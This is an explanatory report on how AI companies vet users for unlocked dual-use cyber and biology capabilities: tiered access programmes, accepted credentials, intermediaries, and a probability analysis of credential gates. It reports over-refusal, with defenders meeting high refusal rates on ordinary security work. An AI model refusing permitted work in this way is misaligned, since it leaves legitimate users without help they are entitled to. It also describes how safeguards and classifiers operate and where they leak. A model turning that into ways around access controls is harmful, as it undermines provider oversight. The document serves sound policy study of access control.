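# Using Professional Credentials to Decide Who Gets Dual-Use AI Capabilities

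## Dual-use AI capabilities and who may unlock them

Dual-use capabilities are things an AI model can do that can be used either to protect or to harm. A standard example is writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, for instance to get into a server without the password. An administrator who learns that the company's mail server may have such a flaw might ask a model to write an exploit for it. If the exploit works, the administrator knows that the flaw is real and the repair is urgent. Someone who wanted to steal the company's mail would ask for the same program, quite possibly in the same words.

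The provider, the company that runs the model and controls its safeguards, cannot tell these two people apart by reading the request more carefully. Only one of them has permission to test the server, and the proof is in a contract or job description outside the conversation. The administrator and the thief can both say that the server belongs to their company. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI made the same point about a much milder request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to patch the code or from someone looking for a way in. Two months later, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the risk depends on the user and their level of access as well as on the model.

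Biology poses the same problem. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons. A developer that can't treat users differently has to release such a capability to everyone or to no one.

AI companies have responded by vetting users themselves. But many other organizations already vet people, including licensing boards, certifiers, drug and pathogen registries, bug bounty platforms, and research institutions. Could they vouch for users, or even decide who gets access in the companies' place?

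### Default safeguards and whom they stop

Default safeguards are the blocks that apply to every user the provider has not approved for broader access. The developer usually trains the model to refuse certain requests and also runs classifiers, which are separate automated systems that scan traffic and can interrupt it if they find signs of misuse.

In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic describes the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative and says that they block most cyber work. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* lists everyday tasks such as code review, patching known issues and looking for vulnerabilities in one's own source code as open to all users. The page warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or exploit validation, and the administrator with the mail server wants to do the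 second of these.

The model's trained refusals limit approved users far more than the outer layer of screening does. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them, and only 2.0% with the outer screening lifted for approved users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. So for work of this kind, switching off the classifiers makes very little difference, and the provider has to give the approved user a different model. OpenAI chose advanced requests on purpose, so the 1.5% is a poor guide to how often ordinary security work is blocked.

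Safeguards do block some ordinary work. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Misjudged requests can also contribute to a loss of access. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily suspend a customer's access after enough suspicious traffic, and the suspension may cover the whole organisation if the customer has not given each user a separate identifier.

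A provider can make a false approval, which gives access to someone who will misuse it, or a false refusal, which denies access to someone with a legitimate need. Blocking everyone reduces false approvals but increases false refusals. Better classifiers would ease this tradeoff, but Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* in June 2026 that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release its strongest cyber model to the public.

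Roland and colleagues want to build the distinction into the model instead. Refusal training and classifiers restrict a model's outputs but leave the underlying capability in place, so a determined user may still get at it. Their method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive domain. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared core, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The provider can then run the same model with the virology module on for one user and off for another. In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, switching a module off worked about as well as never having trained on that material. The largest model in their scaling tests had 5 billion parameters, so the method needs more work before a provider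 could rely on it. Somebody would also still have to decide which users get the module, which is the harder question.

### From one pilot to several tiers

In a trusted access programme, a provider vets users and gives those it approves unlocked access, with some of the default blocks loosened. OpenAI started its pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check could do security tasks with less friction, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models.

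Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely, to a small group of organisations it had chosen. SiliconANGLE, in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), put the first group at about 50; Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), had put it at about 40. A separate Cyber Verification Program was open to vetted security professionals. OpenAI chose broader access, announcing on 14 April that it was extending its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to those willing to undergo further checks.

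Over the summer the two approaches drew closer. Anthropic added 150 organisations to Glasswing on 2 June, including operators of power, water and healthcare services. OpenAI divided its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers on 10 August. It then held back part of its next model, Astra. This was the first model it had rated "Critical", the level above "High" on its scale of cyber capability. Axios reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). On 6 October Anthropic relaunched the Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and began moving Glasswing members into it. Most recently, on 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT‑6 Cyber, which even organisations in its upper tier need separate approval to use.

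All of this concerns computer security. Approval under Anthropic's cyber programme leaves its safeguards on biological research exactly as they were.

Using professional credentials to control access leaves the decision with the provider. OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". According to its current help page on OpenAI Daybreak, however, the company reviews each request before enabling access and approves none automatically. Users can also lose access because of the provider's errors. In one case, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual accounts affected, apologised, and invited the users to reapply with no guarantee of regaining access.

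### Credentials, and the three parties to them

A credential is a checkable statement by one party that a person or organisation has a certain identity, skill, status or permission. The issuer grants it, the holder has it, and the relying party acts on it. For example, CREST, an industry body for security testing, certifies penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report the weak points. If a tester cites a CREST certificate in an application to Anthropic, CREST is the issuer, the tester is the holder and Anthropic is the relying party.

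Credentials are useful to a relying party because it does not have to know how to examine a penetration tester itself. It still has to know how reliable the issuer's examination is, whether the certificate is genuine, and whether the issuer has since withdrawn it. A copy from the holder does not show any of this, so Anthropic asks applicants for links to a public registry or an issuer's directory and usually does not accept a screenshot.

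People use the words for different credentials loosely, and the differences matter once a provider starts relying on them.

| Kind | Usual holder | What the issuer states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A person | The holder may legally practise an occupation that is closed to others | A state medical board's licence to practise medicine |
| Certification | A person | The holder has met a standard, usually by examination | CREST Registered Tester |
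| Accreditation | An organisation | The organisation meets a standard | CREST's accreditation of a testing firm |
| Registration | A person or an organisation | The holder may handle specified controlled items | Registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration to handle controlled drugs |
| Platform reputation | A person | The holder has a certain record of work on the platform | A history of accepted reports on a bug bounty platform, where companies pay outsiders to find flaws |

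CREST appears twice because it certifies people and accredits firms. A provider that confused the two could take a firm's accreditation as proof that every employee had passed an examination. Platform reputation differs from the other credentials because it builds up as companies accept the holder's reports, with no examination or grant of permission.

None of the five would show a provider whether the mail server belongs to the person asking. A certified tester can attack a system without the owner's consent just as an uncertified one can. The provider's own approval does not show that the owner has consented either. OpenAI tells its customers that trusted access governs which models they may use and does not set the scope of a particular job. It advises them to check each sensitive action the model proposes against what the system's owner has authorised.

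### Four ways to use a credential

A provider can bring outside credentials into its decisions under four arrangements, and they differ in how much of the decision it gives away.

A provider keeps the most control over access when it treats a credential as evidence, weighs it with other proof, and makes the decision itself. Anthropic works this way now. A company's own red team, the staff who test its systems by attacking them, can support an application by citing members' certifications, but it can submit published research or a redacted test report instead. *Cyber Verification Program*, a current Anthropic help page, adds that meeting the description does not guarantee approval.

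Under *automatic acceptance*, the provider defines a tier, names a credential, and admits every holder whose credential it confirms is genuine and current, without judging each case. It can still remove a credential from the list if the issuer proves careless, but it cannot turn away an individual holder who seems unsuitable. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's current terms go this far, since both companies reserve the right to refuse access.

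A *delegated decision* goes further by letting the outside body choose who gets which tier, with the provider carrying out that choice. For example, a national association of security testers might send a provider a list of names with a tier for each, and the provider would switch on the access. The issuer then has to judge whether a particular person should have a particular model, which few existing issuers have ever had to do. Under automatic acceptance, it can keep examining people in network security without considering AI. Anthropic's top tier, for teams that test systems such as power grids, comes closest to a delegated decision because the company reviews those applications in collaboration with the US government, though this is still well short of handing over the decision.

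With *hosted access*, an approved intermediary uses the model on behalf of clients, who get no access themselves. Anthropic already allows this as a "managed service": the intermediary's staff use the model on a customer's systems, and the customer receives finished work, such as a report, without prompting the model or seeing its raw output. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak customers to extend their access to clients, but its partner programme lets approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build its cyber capabilities into their own products and services, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Such a product is not hosted access if customers can type their own instructions to the unlocked model, because the intermediary is then passing its access on. Anthropic does not yet take applications for products of that sort.

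The administrator with the mail server could hire an approved firm and get an answer without being vetted by the provider. The firm would have to check whether the server belonged to the client. It is better placed than the provider to do this because it signs a contract with the client and can ask for evidence of who has authority over the machine.

Real programmes do not always fit these categories. Once Anthropic has approved a large company, the company's administrator assigns access to individual employees. The company can fill up to 75 seats in the middle tier and has no default limit in the lowest. Anthropic does not assess each employee, so it has arguably delegated that decision to the employer.

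The better reading is that Anthropic has not delegated the decision. It chose the organisation and the tier, and the administrator only distributes the access Anthropic granted. In the two upper tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application. The employer is also the customer, so no outside body is involved, and the arrangement still only provides evidence for Anthropic's decision. The decision would become a delegated one if the administrator could give access to people at other organisations or choose their tier. If employees began using the model on behalf of clients, that would be hosted access, which Anthropic must approve separately. Even so, a provider can be strict about organisations and know very little about the individuals who use the model. There can be many such individuals in the lowest tier, which is open to developers and other staff who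 do some security work.

### Certifying users and auditing developers

In American debates about AI, "independent verification" usually means checking AI developers and their models. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo written after a US export directive temporarily suspended access to one of Anthropic's models, discusses bills that would create independent verification organisations. The government would license these private firms to verify AI companies' safety claims and procedures. Under the FRONTIER Act as it stood in August 2026, a firm that found an imminent catastrophic risk in a model would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. This procedure does not include checking whether a given user is a genuine security tester.

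Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a fuller case for this kind of auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define it as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information, and they want it to cover risks including misuse by customers. An auditor could therefore examine a trusted access programme and report, for example, that the provider approves people without making the checks it advertises. The auditor would assess the quality of the vetting without deciding who gets access.

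Sexton worries that verification organisations could become rubber stamps, because the AI companies they audit would be paying them. A body that certifies users typically charges the applicants instead, so it has an incentive to pass too many of them.

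## What AI companies now ask applicants to prove

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all vet people and organisations before giving them unlocked access, but only Anthropic says which outside credentials it will consider. OpenAI and Google describe their criteria in general terms. OpenAI, for example, tells applicants exactly which security key to buy but doesn't say whether a professional certificate would help.

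### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until 6 October 2026 and now has three. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit writing. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the infrastructure that moves money between banks.

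| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

High demand has already pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target. An organisation waiting for a decision on an upper tier gets access to a lower tier in the meantime if it qualifies.

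Some activities are prohibited in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent. Most of these rules don't restrict honest users, but the ban on denial-of-service attacks probably does a little, since companies sometimes pay testers to overload their systems to see what breaks.

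An individual applying for Defense Access must show a physical government photo ID, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and accept the terms. Anthropic does not require a certificate or professional membership at this level, so it learns who the applicant is but relies on the applicant's own account for much of the rest.

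The upper tiers also require applicants to have tighter security. An organisation seeking Red Team Access must attest that its staff use phishing-resistant sign-in and work on devices it controls, and that it carries out background checks. Anthropic does not specify what a background check must cover, although this is the only point in the process where anyone looks into individual testers' pasts.

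Anthropic keeps checking participants after approving them. It requires most of them to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff review what the automated systems flag. On its developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its seat limit loses the unlocked access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

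The US government takes part in reviews only for the top tier. Applicants for that tier must show that they have authority to test critical systems and list the activities they cannot carry out with Red Team Access. Operating a power grid is not enough by itself, and Anthropic steers most operators of critical infrastructure to Defense Access. In its guidance, Anthropic does not say whether officials advise on applicants or can veto them.

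### The outside proofs Anthropic accepts

Outside credentials matter mainly for Red Team Access. Anthropic lists the following, along with some alternatives for applicants who have none of them.

| Proof | What it is | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| OSCP, GPEN, CREST Registered Tester | Certifications that individual testers earn by examination | In-house and government red teams; small testing firms |
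| CREST or CHECK accreditation | Approval of a testing firm, by an industry body (CREST) or under a British government scheme (CHECK) | Testing firms |
| FedRAMP 3PAO status | Recognition as an assessor of cloud services for US federal agencies | Testing firms |
| Full membership of FIRST | Membership of an international association of incident response teams | Testing firms |
| CVE Numbering Authority listing | Authority to assign entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws | Testing firms |
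| Recent CVE credit | Public acknowledgement for finding a catalogued flaw | Testing firms |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, SOC 2 Type II report | An outside auditor's finding on how an organisation manages its own security | In-house red teams |

A testing firm needs to provide only one of the forms of evidence open to it, in its own name, but some are much weaker than others. An accreditation means somebody has examined the firm, while a CVE credit may mean only that one of its employees once found a flaw and reported it properly.

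Anthropic asks a smaller firm with none of these for a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two or more testers with certifications such as the OSCP, and recent evidence from real work, such as a redacted test report or a client reference. A firm that opened six months ago and has none of the listed proofs does not fit any published route, even if its testers are good.

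An in-house red team must show that its employer runs a serious security programme. It can use one of the two audit documents, the cybersecurity section of the company's annual report, or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. It must also give the team's name, lead and approximate headcount. It can show the team's skill with certifications, public work or a redacted test report. A government red team can show its skill in the same ways, but does not need to provide evidence of a security programme. Operators of critical infrastructure can cite a security obligation in their sector instead of an audit, but must also provide their listing in the sector's registry.

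Of these routes, only the one for small firms requires a certificate. A certificate does very little for someone who works alone. A freelance tester with an OSCP can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't require it. To go higher, the tester would have to form a company and then either wait a year and find a second certified tester, or obtain one of the proofs open to testing firms, such as a CVE credit, in the company's name.

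The administrator whose mail server may be flawed is in a similar position. Defense Access may be enough, since it covers validating a vulnerability. But developing an exploit requires Red Team Access, and a company with one administrator has no red team to name. It would have to hire an approved testing firm for that work.

In-house and government teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is the right thing to ask, but a team confirms it only once, in the application, before planning the tests. Anthropic learns from this that the team has an approval rule, but not whether the team follows it.

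A rejected applicant keeps any lower tier it has won and can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Access

OpenAI's Daybreak Access has two tiers. Blue reduces refusals on some general-purpose models for defensive work. Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and includes models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity. When OpenAI launched the tiers in August, it said both were available to approved individuals and organisations. According to its current overview, individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few may hold Red as an exception.

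GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests from approved Blue users, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check OpenAI offers to individuals and still face the standard safeguards on the newest models.

Those checks start with the account. An individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and account recovery by email. They must also register a physical security key, a small device that proves the person signing in has it with them. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to comply. Applicants must complete these steps before an outside company, Persona, checks their identity.

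The hardware key protects an account from thieves after OpenAI has approved it, but it doesn't verify the user's profession or honesty. This protection matters because a stolen Blue account would be useful to the people OpenAI is trying to exclude. A user with no qualifying key left can lose approval and, OpenAI warns, must then repeat the identity check and go through a new review.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a separate process for organisations. The organisation fills in a form, and Persona emails its contact to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate equivalent of an identity check. OpenAI then assesses the organisation's eligibility and suitability itself and decides whether to approve it for Blue, Red or both. Red organisations must use single sign-on, so that each employee logs in through the company's own system. By default, those approved for GPT-6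 Cyber can reach it through OpenAI's programming interface only from network addresses they have registered.

Paying customers must also meet these requirements. A commercial contract does not guarantee access, and a customer who buys the models through Amazon's cloud still needs OpenAI's approval.

OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion concerns how much good the applicant could do rather than whether the applicant is trustworthy, and it probably favours large security companies over a lone researcher with a clean record. OpenAI's guidance for applicants does not mention the OSCP, CREST or any other professional credential. A reviewer may well give weight to one, but applicants have no way of knowing.

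OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse and also relies on its other safeguards. This is a fair description of a check on identity and stated purpose, because a real employee of a real company can pass it and misuse the model later.

### Partners that run the model for their clients

Many organisations will never pass these checks, or lack the staff to use the access if they do. Both companies try to reach these organisations through intermediaries.

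OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners including the consultancies KPMG and Accenture, the testing firms NCC Group and SpecterOps, and the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The partner holds Blue or Red access, which does not pass to the client. The partner agrees on the limits of the job with the client and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. OpenAI allows managed services, which work much as Anthropic's do, and product integrations, in which the partner builds the model into a tool that does a bounded task and returns a selected output.

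OpenAI chooses the partners itself, and applying does not guarantee a place or access to a model. It says safeguards "can include" identity verification, a defined testing scope, logging and human oversight, depending on the work, but this wording does not commit the company to a fixed minimum.

*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why Anthropic favours arrangements of this kind. The greatest risk arises when a user can talk to the model directly and try to steer it. Someone who can only receive a patch or a security alert has much less to misuse. Since August, Anthropic has used the same idea in its product Claude Security. Customers on its Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest fixes, but cannot prompt the model during the scan. If the administrator's company had that plan and the mail server's source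 code, it might get the flaw repaired without anyone applying for anything, but it would not get the exploit.

Anthropic asks intermediaries to apply separately for each service they run. The intermediary must already be in the Cyber Verification Program. It then explains how the service works, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a named company officer signs off. Anthropic also accepts applications for products whose customers cannot direct the model, but only for defensive work.

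These requirements all concern the testing firm that applies for access. Anthropic's list of things to prepare does not include how the firm will verify that a client owns the system it wants attacked. A good testing firm checks ownership anyway, because its staff could face legal action for attacking a stranger's server. The provider is relying on that incentive and on having chosen good firms.

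### Biology access and the applicant's institution

OpenAI's biology programmes depend mainly on the institution an applicant works for. The broadest of them covers its general-purpose models and is open only to organisations. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity, proof of affiliation, and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission. A vaccine laboratory that wants help with vaccine design meets this test easily, but an accounting firm would have to explain how the same work fits its mission.

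The institution then takes on its own duties. The terms refer to channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats, meaning misuse by the institution's own people. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. It also agrees to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties arising from use that breaches the terms, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. This gives a university a financial reason to monitor its researchers, although it could not cover the full cost of an epidemic.

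Two further programmes are more selective. One, OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program, is for chosen institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and how they intend to use the models. The models may give approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with making weapons.

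GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences research, is in the top tier. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the company offers it to vetted developers of defensive tools and to selected US government and allied partners with approved public health or biodefence missions. The developer scheme accepts qualified applicants from any country. OpenAI is working with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and has extended access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. It also supports Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds systems to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

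A well-known institution such as Lawrence Livermore is easy to recognise without a certificate. Small biotechnology companies and little-known universities are harder to verify, and the published requirements do not name an outside document that would be enough to verify them, such as a registration to handle dangerous pathogens. OpenAI can ask for more documentation and judge it case by case. Independent biologists cannot apply because they have no institution to apply through.

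The institution in effect already acts as an informal issuer of credentials by stating that the researcher belongs to it and that the work is part of its mission. OpenAI still decides whether that statement is sufficient.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Google started later, with organisations only. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners. Google gave the first places to governments, critical infrastructure operators and the technology platforms on which much other software depends. They received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws.

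Google runs background checks on applicant organisations, which verify their security history and examine their "record of ethical operations", according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Google does not say what would count as a bad record. Approved organisations may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, must track how those employees use it, and may not share or resell it. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, so they must be customers before they can be vetted.

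The programme soon covered more capable models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to a select group of Fairwind defenders (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 1 October 2026). But Google does not reserve every model with security uses for vetted partners. In November it opened Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*, 2026). DeepMind had used agents built on that model to prove security guarantees for the code behind the messaging app Signal.

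### When the checks go wrong

The best-documented error is the verification fault that OpenAI apologised for. OpenAI's troubleshooting page does not describe the fault or give the number of Blue accounts affected. Since OpenAI responded by removing access, its system had most likely approved some people without checking them properly. If so, the fault could have let in people who did not qualify, and removing access shut out any legitimate users in that group until they had reapplied under the current rules.

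Other evidence comes from users' posts on OpenAI's community forum. Nobody has verified these posts, and they don't show how common such problems are, because people who pass a check quickly rarely write about it.

In the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher at a large company reports passing Persona's identity check, then receiving a message that either their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. A support agent replied that staff could not override or explain the result, and that the process allowed no retries or appeals. The user adds that Anthropic had approved them instantly, and that OpenAI had approved a colleague on the same team after a few tries. The two companies thus seem to have reached opposite decisions about the same person, although the user was applying to OpenAI for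 personal research outside their job.

Alenezi, a bug bounty hunter in Saudi Arabia, describes in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* about ten failed attempts to verify their identity with a national identity card and a passport. Alenezi says they work only on authorised targets. Another user in the thread, from South Korea, reports more than 100 failed attempts to photograph a national identity card, after which the system refused to start a check. That user had since obtained a new passport but could not submit it. An automated system could easily mistake repeated failures to scan a genuine card for attempted forgery.

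Some of these refusals may be due to where the applicants are. Both users say their countries are on OpenAI's general list of supported countries, but OpenAI warns that Daybreak is not available in every region.

Unlike the replies those users received, OpenAI's current guidance allows another attempt where the system offers one. OpenAI still says that support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but honest applicants then don't know whether to send a clearer photograph, change a setting or give up. A professional credential would not have helped any of these users, because the process stopped before anyone considered their work.

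### Which arrangement each programme uses

Every programme that gives an applicant direct access treats outside information as evidence and leaves the decision with the provider.

| Programme | What the provider relies on | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Identity or business check, the applicant's description of its work | Evidence |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | The same, plus outside credentials or samples of work | Evidence |
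| Anthropic, Specialized Access | The same, plus proof of authority and a review involving the US government | Evidence, with some features of a delegated decision |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue and Red | Persona's checks and OpenAI's own assessment | Evidence |
| OpenAI, biology programmes | The institution's identity, mission and controls | Evidence |
| Google, Fairwind | Google's background check on the organisation | Evidence |
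| Anthropic's approved services and products; OpenAI's partner programme | An intermediary that the provider has approved | Hosted access |

None of the three companies has said that it accepts a professional credential automatically, and none has handed the decision to an outside body. Anthropic's rules for testing firms come closest. Anthropic names the credentials, asks for only one, and prefers links it can check with the issuer. But it currently promises only to consider a firm with, say, a current CREST accreditation, whereas automatic acceptance would require it to promise that firm access.

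Decisions at the lowest level may already happen without human review. If the forum user's account of "instant" approval by Anthropic is accurate, a person had little time to read the application. An automated check that fast can confirm an identity document, but the document does not show that its owner tests software for a living.

Failing a check by Persona, an outside company, can end an application to OpenAI. Passing does not guarantee access, which Persona has no power to grant.

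## What a credential tells a provider about a user

An applicant who passes Persona's check has shown OpenAI that they are the person named on an identity document. Before unlocking a model, a provider would also like to know whether the applicant is competent, how they have behaved in the past, whether they have permission for the job at hand, and what they intend to do with the answer. The provider should consider these questions separately instead of asking only whether the user is trustworthy, because a credential can be excellent evidence on one and irrelevant to another.

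### Five separate claims

| Claim | Credentials that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the applicant is who they say they are | Any credential whose issuer did identity proofing, meaning a check that the applicant is the real person named in the documents | Whether the person now citing the credential is its holder |
| Competence: the applicant can do the work | Certification, platform reputation and usually a licence; for a firm, accreditation | Whether the skill is current, and which of a firm's employees have it |
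| Past conduct: the applicant has no history of serious misconduct | A licence or registration, if the issuer checks records; platform reputation | Anything that nobody noticed, reported or recorded |
| Authorisation: the applicant may do this particular job | Registration, in part; otherwise a contract or the owner's written consent | Whether the applicant will stay within the permission |
| Present intent: the applicant means to use the result legitimately | None directly | Almost everything |

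Identity is the easiest of these to establish. Knowing it lets a provider ban a user and the police find them, though it isn't evidence of good character. The provider has to check that the credential belongs to the applicant, who may be using someone else's identity, and then protect the approved account from theft.

Past conduct is harder to judge because a holder with a clean record may have behaved well or may have misbehaved without being caught. A clean record is therefore better evidence of good conduct when someone was watching the holder closely.

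Authorisation applies to a particular piece of work. The administrator with the mail server may be authorised to attack that machine this week, but not a supplier's. A certificate that lasts for years cannot show what its holder is currently authorised to do. Registration comes closest, since it permits the holder to handle specified items, but permission to keep a dangerous substance does not cover everything the holder might do with it.

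A credential holder's intent can change soon after the credential is issued. A provider can guess at that intent from the holder's past conduct and from how much they would lose if caught. Unlike the issuer, the provider can also see what the holder asks the model to do.

Certifiers are good at examining competence, but proof of competence can mislead a provider. Skilled people have more legitimate uses for an exploit, so a certificate is some evidence of an honest purpose. But stealing with a working exploit also takes skill, and a trained tester has far more of it than a novice, so misuse by a certificate holder can do more damage.

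The expert may also gain less from the model, because they could have written the exploit without it. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the job the model does. If it produces one component and leaves the rest to the user, access is most dangerous when the user is skilled. As models become able to complete whole attacks unaided, novices catch up with experts in the harm they can do, and excluding people with no training prevents more harm than it used to.

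### What the credential does to the odds

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the credential = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the ratio of malicious to legitimate applicants. The likelihood ratio is the share of malicious applicants who hold the credential divided by the share of legitimate applicants who do. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and the credential doesn't help the provider tell the two groups apart, however hard the examination was.

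In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, 20 are malicious and 9,980 are legitimate, so the odds that an applicant is malicious are 1 to 499. If 10% of the malicious applicants and 60% of the legitimate ones hold the credential, the likelihood ratio is 10/60, or one sixth, and the odds among holders fall to 1 to 2,994.

Suppose the provider admits every credential holder and refuses everyone else. It would admit 5,988 legitimate users and 2 malicious ones, and refuse 3,992 legitimate users and 18 malicious ones.

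The provider stopped 90% of the malicious applicants, but it refused about 222 legitimate people for each malicious one it stopped (3,992 divided by 18). The credential requirement is better than admitting everybody only if one malicious user does more than about 222 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal.

The gate admits 2,994 legitimate users for each malicious one, so if a malicious user does more harm than 2,994 wrongful refusals, the provider does better to keep the capability locked for all 10,000 users, including credential holders. With these numbers, the gate is the best of the three policies only when a malicious user does as much harm as about 222 to 2,994 wrongful refusals.

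Changing one percentage at a time moves both limits:

| Legitimate applicants who hold it | Malicious applicants who hold it | Legitimate users refused | Malicious users stopped | Gate beats admitting everyone above | Gate beats refusing everyone below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 3,992 | 18 | about 222 times | 2,994 times |
| 60% | 50% | 3,992 | 10 | about 399 times | about 599 times |
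| 95% | 10% | 499 | 18 | about 28 times | about 4,741 times |

If half of the malicious applicants hold the credential, there are hardly any conditions under which requiring it is the right choice. A credential that works well at first could reach this point, because once a provider publishes its list of accepted credentials, people who want to misuse the model have a reason to obtain one.

The last row is more surprising, because even a perfect credential, one that no malicious applicant could get, would lower the first break-even figure only from 222 to about 200 if 40% of legitimate applicants still lacked it. Getting the credential to nearly all legitimate applicants lowers the figure to 28. A provider choosing among credentials should therefore consider which legitimate applicants would lack each one at least as carefully as it considers who might cheat to get it.

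A provider can reach more legitimate applicants by accepting several alternative proofs, as Anthropic does for testing firms, but this will probably let in more malicious ones too. If a longer list of proofs covers 95% of legitimate applicants and 50% of malicious ones, it admits 3,493 more legitimate users and 8 more malicious users than the original gate. The longer list is then the better policy if admitting a malicious user does less than about 437 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a legitimate one. That may well be true of everyday malware analysis, but it is very unlikely to be true of work on a pathogen that could start an epidemic.

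The arithmetic also assumes that every malicious user does the same harm. Suppose instead that each of the 2 with the credential is skilled enough to do ten times as much damage as each of the 18 without it. The gate still stops 90% of the malicious applicants, but it prevents less than half of the harm (18 of 38 units), and even less if some of those it turns away find another model.

A second security certificate adds much less evidence than the first, because testers who pass one examination often go on to pass another. Two credentials that each have a likelihood ratio of one sixth combine to give one thirty-sixth only if holding one doesn't change the chance of holding the other, both among malicious applicants and among legitimate ones. A check on something different, such as consent from the owner of the system being tested, is likely to add more.

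### Why detected fraud gives no fraud rate

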